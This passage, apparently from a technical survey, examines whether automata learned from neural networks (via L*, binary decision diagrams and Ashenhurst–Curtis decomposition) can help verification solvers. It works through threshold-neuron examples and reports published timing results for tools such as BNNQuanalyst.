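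To answer a verification query, a program combines the extracted automaton with two others, one for the permitted inputs and one for the undesired outputs. The property holds exactly when the combined automaton accepts nothing. Checking this takes time proportional to the number of states.

This makes the method sound and complete, with no cells to choose and no random tests. The automaton also describes the network's behaviour on all inputs, so it can be used for other questions, such as which input values are enough to determine the output. Bollig uses the same constructions to prove the broader result that a program can decide any property of ReLU networks that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". One such property is that two networks always choose the same class.

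The theory is less complete for curved activations. For properties of this kind, a decision procedure that covers ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU would solve Alfred Tarski's problem about arithmetic with the exponential function, which is not known to be decidable.

In an exact translation, the number of states can grow exponentially with the total number of binary digits in the network's weights. The alphabet also grows with the number of inputs and outputs. For a classifier with 784 input pixels and ten outputs, each column has 794 digits, so there are 2⁷⁹⁴ possible columns.

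A better construction cannot remove this problem in general unless P = NP, because small networks can encode hard logic puzzles. In the puzzle known as 3SAT, a list of clauses each combine three true-or-false variables with "or", and the task is to make every clause true at once. With 0 for false and 1 for true, a network can evaluate a clause with one unit:

1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃).

The result for each clause is 0 if all three of its values are 0, and 1 otherwise. For a negated variable, the network uses 1 − r in place of r. Another layer adds up the results, and a few more units force the inputs to be 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the total can equal the number of clauses.

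If a program could always translate such a network into an automaton in polynomial time, it could also solve every 3SAT puzzle in polynomial time, because checking whether the automaton accepts anything is fast. P would then equal NP. This argument rules out only a polynomial-time translation. There could still be one whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

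Sälzer and colleagues describe their approach as "conceptual rather than practical" and report no experiments. They suggest applying it to a few consecutive layers, or reading only the digits before the binary point to trade precision for speed.

### Transformers and state-space models

Transformers also read sequences, but at each new symbol they use stored values for the earlier ones rather than a state of fixed size, so the stored information grows with the sequence. L* can still use membership queries, but Weiss and colleagues' cells divide a space with a fixed number of dimensions, so they can't be applied directly to a transformer's stored values.

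A learner can instead ignore the internal values and use only the network's outputs. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, does this with recurrent networks and looks for counterexamples by testing. The method doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it also works with transformers. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, use an extension of L* to extract automata from transformers trained on languages that a finite automaton can recognise.

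State-space models, an alternative to transformers, carry a fixed-size state from one symbol to the next. Weiss and colleagues' method makes no assumptions about how a network updates its state, so it could in principle apply to these models unchanged.

The alphabet is a larger obstacle in both cases. A current language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, whereas Henry and colleagues put the limit of current learning algorithms at a few hundred symbols. Someone would first have to group the tokens into symbols, which is safe only if the model responds in the same way to every token in a group.

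## Could a learned automaton tell a solver where to cut?

Once an automaton has read part of its input, its state contains everything about that part that can still affect the answer. This suggests decomposing a network's function by processing some of the inputs first and passing on only the state. For functions with binary inputs, the theory of logic circuits shows exactly when such a cut saves anything.

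### How much has to cross a cut

Take a function f with binary inputs and divide the inputs into two groups, x and y. An Ashenhurst–Curtis decomposition, a standard tool in circuit design, writes the function as

f(x, y) = g(h(x), y),

where h(x) is a list of r bits. It is useful if r is smaller than the number of inputs in x. In *A Relational Approach to Functional Decomposition of Logic Circuits*, x is the bound set, y is the free set, and the value passed from h to g is the bridge variable. Finding a decomposition then means working out the bridge variable's value for each row of the function's truth table.

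A decomposition with r bits exists exactly when the partial inputs x fall into at most 2ʳ residual classes. The proof is short in both directions:

- Suppose f(x, y) = g(h(x), y). Any two partial inputs with the same h(x) leave the same function of y, so there are at most as many classes as values of h(x), which is 2ʳ.
- Suppose there are at most 2ʳ classes. Number them in binary and let h(x) be the number of x's class. For each class, g can use any one of its members in place of x, because all of them leave the same function of y.

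### Reading the cut from an automaton

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a finite automaton without loops that reads a fixed number of bits in a fixed order. Level k contains the states it can be in after reading k bits, and the diagram's width is the number of states in its largest level. For a given order, every function has exactly one smallest diagram, apart from the naming of states, as de Oliveira Oliveira and Van den Broeck (2025) explain in *Symbolic Functional Decomposition*. No two states at the same level of this diagram accept the same set of continuations, because merging them would give a smaller diagram.

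The link to circuit design follows from these definitions. In the smallest diagram, each state at level k stands for one residual class of the first k inputs, so the diagram contains both parts of the decomposition. A program computes h(x) by running the diagram on x and recording the state it reaches, then computes g by starting from that state and reading y.

L* finds residual classes, so it could in principle learn this diagram from a network's outputs. A program could then look for a level with few states. Levels near the start and the end always have few states, so the interesting ones are near the middle.

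### Two neurons with eight inputs

Consider a neuron with eight binary inputs that fires if their weighted sum reaches a threshold, and cut after the fourth input. In a counting neuron, every weight is 1. If the threshold is 5, only the number of active inputs in the first half matters:

| Active inputs in the first half | Partial inputs of this kind | Active inputs needed in the second half |
|---|---|---|
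| 0 | 1 | impossible |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | at least 3 |
| 3 | 4 | at least 2 |
| 4 | 1 | at least 1 |

The 16 partial inputs fall into five classes, so three bits can replace four. The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. A counting neuron with 100 inputs has at most 51 classes after the first 50 inputs, so six bits can replace 50.

The classes also provide the assumption for a proof. Suppose the property is that the neuron never fires when at most two inputs in each half are active. The first half guarantees a count of 0, 1 or 2, and in each case the second half would need at least three active inputs for the neuron to fire, but it has at most two. This always works for a true property that restricts the two halves separately, because the classes keep everything that affects the output. A proof that uses ranges at a cut between layers may fail even when the property is true.

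If the neuron instead has weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each half and a threshold of 16, the first half can add up to any whole number from 0 to 15, and each partial input gives a different sum. If the sum is s, the second half must supply at least 16 − s, which is a different requirement for every s. The 16 partial inputs therefore fall into 16 classes, so h can only copy its input and the cut saves nothing.

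### The order of the inputs

The neuron with weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 adds two four-bit numbers and tests whether the total reaches 16. Cutting between the two numbers means passing on the whole of the first one. Suppose the automaton instead reads the two inputs with weight 8, then the two with weight 4, and so on. After four inputs the total so far is a multiple of 4, and the remaining inputs can add at most 6. There are only three classes:

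- If the total is 8 or less, the neuron cannot fire.
- If it is 12, the neuron needs at least 4 more.
- If it is 16 or more, the neuron will fire.

Two bits are now enough, and this order never produces more than four classes at any level. The number of classes at a cut depends only on which inputs come before it. There are 70 ways to choose half of eight inputs, and about 10²⁹ ways to choose half of 100. Finding the best order for a Boolean function is NP-hard in general, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*.

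This is awkward for a learner, which needs an order before it can start. If the order is bad, L* has to build a large automaton, which does not directly show which order would have been better. An engineer can sometimes guess a good order from what the inputs mean, for example by putting corresponding digits of two numbers next to each other.

### A cut through the inputs

CoVeNN's cuts are different because they separate early layers from later ones. All the inputs enter before such a cut, so y is empty. A network that answers yes or no then has only two residual classes, one for each answer. One bit is enough to distinguish them, but h would have to be the entire network.

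The number of classes can therefore show which inputs to process together, but not which layer to cut at. This approach might suit a network that combines readings from several sensors, if the output depends only on a summary of each sensor's readings.

Residual classes also depend only on the function, so the network may have no layer or group of neurons that computes h. In that case, a solver can't cut the network into two pieces. It needs new functions for h and g, such as the two halves of the diagram, and a proof that together they match the network.

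### Learning the function before decomposing it

De Oliveira Oliveira and Van den Broeck study a different decomposition of the same diagrams. Their algorithm receives the diagram of a function f, a circuit C with k inputs, and a class of functions that count as simple. It decides whether

f = C(f₁, …, f_k)

for some functions f₁ to f_k in the class. Each of these functions may read all the inputs. They are simpler than f only in the sense that their diagrams belong to the chosen class and have limited width.

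The difference matters for a function that checks whether its first four inputs equal its last four. After four inputs it has 16 residual classes, so an Ashenhurst–Curtis cut there saves nothing. But the function is the AND of four comparisons, x₁ = x₅, x₂ = x₆, x₃ = x₇ and x₄ = x₈, and each comparison has a diagram of width 2.

De Oliveira Oliveira and Van den Broeck use a second-order finite automaton to describe a class of functions. A diagram is a sequence of layers, each of which lists the transitions from one level to the next. For a given width there are only finitely many layers, so each can serve as a symbol. An automaton can read a diagram as a sequence of these symbols, and the class consists of the functions whose diagrams it accepts.

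Their main theorem limits the running time to

2^(p^O(2^m)) · |A|^k · |D|,

where p is the maximum width of the parts, m is the number of gates in C, |A| is the size of the second-order automaton, and |D| is the size of f's diagram. With the other quantities fixed, the time grows only in proportion to |D|. The same form of bound holds if the algorithm has to find the circuit too, given a limit on its number of gates.

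The first factor can be enormous. It comes from another theorem, for the case where every intermediate result has width at most w, which gives

2^O(m·w²·log w) · |A|^k · |D|.

Combining two functions of width p with AND or OR can produce width p², so a circuit of depth d can reach width p^(2^d). For one AND of two functions of width 2, w can be 4, and m is 3 because the definition counts each input as a gate. With logarithms to base 2, m·w²·log w is then 96. Even if the constant hidden by the O is 1, the factor is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. This is a worst-case upper bound, and the paper reports no experiments showing typical running times.

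De Oliveira Oliveira and Van den Broeck also point out that the algorithm doesn't need f's diagram in advance. If a teacher answers membership and equivalence queries, L* can learn the diagram with a number of queries polynomial in its width and the number of inputs, and the algorithm can then decompose it. This is close to using automata learning to find decompositions, but it doesn't help with a single verification query, because the exact diagram is learned first and is already enough to settle that query. A program only has to check whether any permitted input leads to an undesired answer, which is easy if the diagram is small.

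### What an equivalence query costs

An exact diagram requires exact equivalence queries. As with recurrent networks, these are at least as hard as verification, because comparing a network with an automaton that rejects everything determines whether the network ever accepts an input. A learner usually needs many equivalence queries, and most of them compare the network with a more complicated automaton than that one.

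Zhang and colleagues measured how much computation this takes on binarized networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is +1 or −1. They compared their tool with an earlier method that learns a decision diagram much as L* learns an automaton. That method uses a SAT solver, a program for Boolean formulas, to answer equivalence queries. For a diagram with n nodes and m variables, it needs n equivalence queries and 6n² + n log m membership queries.

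The test network has 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, and distinguishes handwritten zeros from eights. The table shows results for a picture of a smiling face. The region contains every image that differs from that picture in at most the given number of pixels. The last column shows how long Zhang and colleagues' tool took to build a diagram directly from the weights.

| Pixels that may change | Images in the region | Nodes in learned diagram | Time to learn | Time to build directly |
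|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 258 | 29 s | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 43,745 | 1,437 | 430 s | 0.02 s |
| 4 | 679,121 | 6,048 | 3,481 s | 0.04 s |
| 5 | 8,303,633 | 12,297 | 25,645 s | 0.09 s |
| 6 | 83,278,001 | unfinished | over the limit | 0.25 s |

With five changed pixels, learning took more than seven hours. By the formula, learning a diagram of that size takes about 900 million membership queries, over a hundred times the number of images in the region. For a network this small, running it on every image would be much faster.

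Learning was quick when the diagram was small. For a picture of a zero with up to five changed pixels, the network gave every image the same class, so the diagram had one node and learning took 1.7 seconds. But in this case the equivalence query that confirmed the diagram was itself the proof of robustness.

### Building diagrams block by block

Zhang and colleagues' tool, BNNQuanalyst, is fast because it uses the network's structure. In a binarized network every neuron is a counting neuron, except that some inputs count when they are off instead of on. A neuron with n inputs and threshold k needs a diagram of at most k(n − k + 1) + 2 nodes, which is 22 for the counting neuron with eight inputs. The tool builds a diagram for each block of layers and then joins them.

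This is also a functional decomposition, with cuts at the existing boundaries between blocks. The tool passes the exact set of patterns each block can produce to the next block, whose diagram has to cover only those. In one small network, the first block turns 16 bits into 25, so at most 2¹⁶ of the 2²⁵ possible patterns can occur. For a larger network and images with up to two changed pixels, the tool took 0.42 seconds when it passed these sets between blocks. Without this step, it either ran for eight hours without finishing or used up 256 GB of memory.

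BNNQuanalyst handled networks with up to 784 inputs and four internal blocks, but only on limited regions of the input space. Over the whole space, it failed on a network with 64 inputs. It also applies only to binarized networks, so the difficulty remains for ordinary ones. Still, it shows that learning a network's behaviour from questions alone can be very wasteful when the weights are available.

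### Training parts that fit into a diagram

Another option is to train small parts from the start. *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (Brassart and Simon, 2026) combines a large network with several small ones that a program can turn into decision diagrams. Each network outputs yes or no, and the final output is the maximum, so a yes from any small network determines the final output.

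The small networks have to be very small. In Brassart and Simon's version, neurons have binary outputs but real-valued weights, so the compact counting diagrams do not apply in general. Turning a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons into a diagram took them 0.18 seconds with ten inputs, 102.5 seconds with 20 and 2,693 seconds with 25. Between 20 and 25 inputs, each added input almost doubled the time on average. With 15 inputs, increasing the hidden layer from 10 to 25 neurons raised the time from 3.4 to 957 seconds.

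A proof about a small network carries over to the whole system whenever the small network outputs yes. For example, suppose a program proves that the small network's output never depends on a person's gender. If the network outputs yes for someone, it also outputs yes for the same person with the gender changed, and so does the whole system. This guarantee doesn't hold when only the large network outputs yes, but the system can flag those cases for a person to check.

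The experiments use four public datasets with binary features. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. Coverage is the share of the system's yes answers that the small networks also give.

| Dataset | Binary inputs | F1, ordinary network | F1, combined system | Coverage, one small network | Coverage, three small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 18 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 75% | 87% |
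| Diabetes | 29 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 87% | 97% |
| Titanic | 16 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 80% | 95% |
| Adult | 113 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 94% | 97% |

The combined system's F1 scores are for three small networks. The coverage figures come from a separate experiment with a lower penalty for wrong yes answers, so the F1 and coverage figures in the table are for different trained systems.

The scores are up to 0.03 lower, although the abstract claims formal analysis of over 94% of decisions "without sacrificing accuracy". The 94% refers only to yes answers. An answer covered by the analysis may also be wrong. On Adult, a single small network answered yes in 26% of the cases where the correct answer was no, and the large network cannot change those answers.

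Brassart and Simon give no compilation times for the small networks in these experiments, and their timing tests stop at 25 inputs, while Adult has 113. They also report no proof of a property such as fairness. As with the racing controllers, the division comes from training, so it does not help with a network that already exists.

### Images, real numbers and reading order

Most networks take real-valued inputs, which have no natural sequence or finite alphabet. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning*, get around both problems for a classifier of handwritten digits. In the version that worked best, they label each pixel as dark or bright and replace each row of 28 pixels with the number of bright ones. Each image becomes a sequence of 28 symbols from an alphabet of 29, which L* can handle.

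But very different images can become the same sequence. A row with 14 bright pixels could have any of about 40 million patterns. To answer a membership query, the program runs the network on a sample of the images that match the sequence. To answer an equivalence query, it compares the hypothesis with a second automaton, learned from example images. This comparison cannot prove that the hypothesis is right, and neither can a comparison with the finite summary that Weiss and colleagues use for recurrent networks. The final automaton was less accurate than the network, and a solver could not rely on it without a separate proof.

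Exact alternatives exist because a digital image already has finitely many values. For example, an automaton could read each 8-bit pixel as eight binary symbols, but a 784-pixel image would then be a sequence of 6,272 symbols.

The exact automaton that Sälzer and colleagues construct also fixes the reading order, because it reads all the inputs together, one digit at a time. The two four-bit numbers needed only three classes in this order, because the automaton compared them digit by digit instead of storing one of them. But the automaton of Sälzer and colleagues can be exponentially large, and it is built from the network's weights rather than learned.

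### An automaton that errs on one side

A proof of safety can use an inexact automaton. Suppose the network "accepts" an input when it gives an undesired output. The automaton must accept every input the network accepts, but it can accept others too. If it rejects every permitted input, so does the network.

Allowing such errors can simplify the automaton. Take a neuron with eight inputs, a threshold of 5, and weights of 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 in each half. It has seven residual classes after the first half. Any four active inputs sum to at most 4.4, so the neuron can fire only if at least five are active. The counting neuron with threshold 5 is therefore an over-approximation, and it has five classes. It is enough to prove that the original neuron never fires when at most two inputs in each half are active. It is too coarse to prove that the neuron stays off when only the four inputs with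 weight 0.9 and one with weight 1.1 are active, although their sum is 4.7.

Accepting one-sided errors could also reduce the number of slow solver queries. A learner could test its hypotheses on random inputs and call the solver only when these tests stop finding mistakes. The solver would then check whether the network accepts any input that the automaton rejects. If so, the learner would use that input as a counterexample and continue. If the solver is sound, a wrong automaton could waste time but could not lead to a false proof.

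For a single property, though, this final check proves more than necessary, because it covers every input that the automaton rejects and the permitted inputs are only some of those. A stronger statement is sometimes easier to prove, as with inductive invariants, but that isn't guaranteed here. If the check is restricted to the permitted inputs, it is just the original query.

### Using one decomposition for many queries

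The effort is easier to justify if many queries can share one decomposition. Once a solver has proved that an automaton over-approximates the network, a program can check further properties on the automaton alone. But if a solver takes ten seconds per query, the diagram that took 25,645 seconds to learn would save time overall only after about 2,600 queries.

Those queries would also have to lie in the region the diagram covers. In a typical robustness benchmark, every query concerns a different image, so a diagram learned around one image is useless for the next. Zhang and colleagues' tool reduces this problem because it can reuse parts of its construction for a new region. The ACAS Xu benchmark has queries about larger regions, but its 186 queries are spread over 45 networks, or about four per network.

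Diagrams have a clearer advantage for questions that ordinary solvers don't answer, such as how many inputs in a region lead to a wrong class. A program can count these inputs in time proportional to the size of the diagram. BNNQuanalyst was on average hundreds of times faster on such questions than a tool that estimates the count. An engineer who needs the failure rate in a region, not just one counterexample, might build the diagram even if that takes a lot of computation.

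### No system of this kind so far

No published system appears to take a decomposition from a learned automaton and pass it to a solver for neural networks. Some existing methods do part of this. The diagram learner that Zhang and colleagues tested uses a SAT solver to check its hypotheses, but it is designed to produce a diagram of the whole function. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which its method had advantages over purely statistical checking, but the method uses its automaton as a substitute for the network, not to divide it.

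The 2008 evaluation of learned assumptions found that dividing the software rarely made larger proofs possible, even with finite alphabets, ready-made components and a model checker to answer the equivalence queries exactly. A feedforward network has none of these advantages, so a learned cut would have to save much more time in the solver to make up for the time spent finding it.
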